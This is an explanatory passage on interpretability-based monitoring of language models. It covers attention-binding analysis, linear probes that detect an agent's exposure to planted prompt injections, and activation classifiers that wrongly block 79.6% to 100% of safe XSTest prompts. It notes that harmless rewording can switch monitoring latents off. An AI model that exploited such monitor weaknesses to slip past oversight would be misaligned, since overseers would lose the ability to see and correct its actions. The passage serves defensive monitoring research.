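Lee and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, using texts that put nine objects in nine boxes. The order of the pairs usually took up two or three dimensions of a head's query-key space, and the object's identity took up nine or ten. Swapping either part between two boxes' keys moved some of the attention to the wrong box. Swapping both moved most of it, while swapping random parts of the same size had almost no effect.

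Researchers can also divide each attention score into a part due to order, a part due to the object and an unexplained remainder. In one example, the order part gave some support to one wrong box and the object part gave some to another. This mistake could easily be missed in the final attention pattern, but a monitor could use the separate parts to detect an unreliable lookup. However, researchers have to know which kind of match to look for, so the method can't yet discover an unfamiliar binding mechanism by itself.

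### When presence is enough

Many audits don't need binding information, because they only check whether a concept or condition is present. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trains a linear probe to detect whether an AI agent has been exposed to instructions planted in material it reads, such as a web page. The probe computes one score just before the agent starts its response. If the policy is to pause after any exposure, it doesn't matter who planted the instruction or whose files it mentions. Similarly, a company that reviews every deletion can use a plain *delete* latent to select messages for review.

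The latent still has to be reliable, and Bolik and colleagues' results suggest that harmless changes in wording can switch latents off. The presence of concepts is also a poor guide when the concepts are common and only some combinations are dangerous. For example, "How do I kill a process that a person started?" and "How do I kill a person who started a process?" contain nearly the same concepts, but only the second is dangerous. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested activation-based classifiers on XSTest, a benchmark that includes safe requests with alarming words. At thresholds that caught 95% of the harmful prompts in the researchers' own data, classifiers trained on pairs of prompts wrongly blocked 79.6% to 100% of XSTest. The paper concludes that such scores work as broad risk detectors but aren't enough on their own to judge context. Missing bindings may be only part of the reason,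 since the classifiers also did worse on categories absent from their training.
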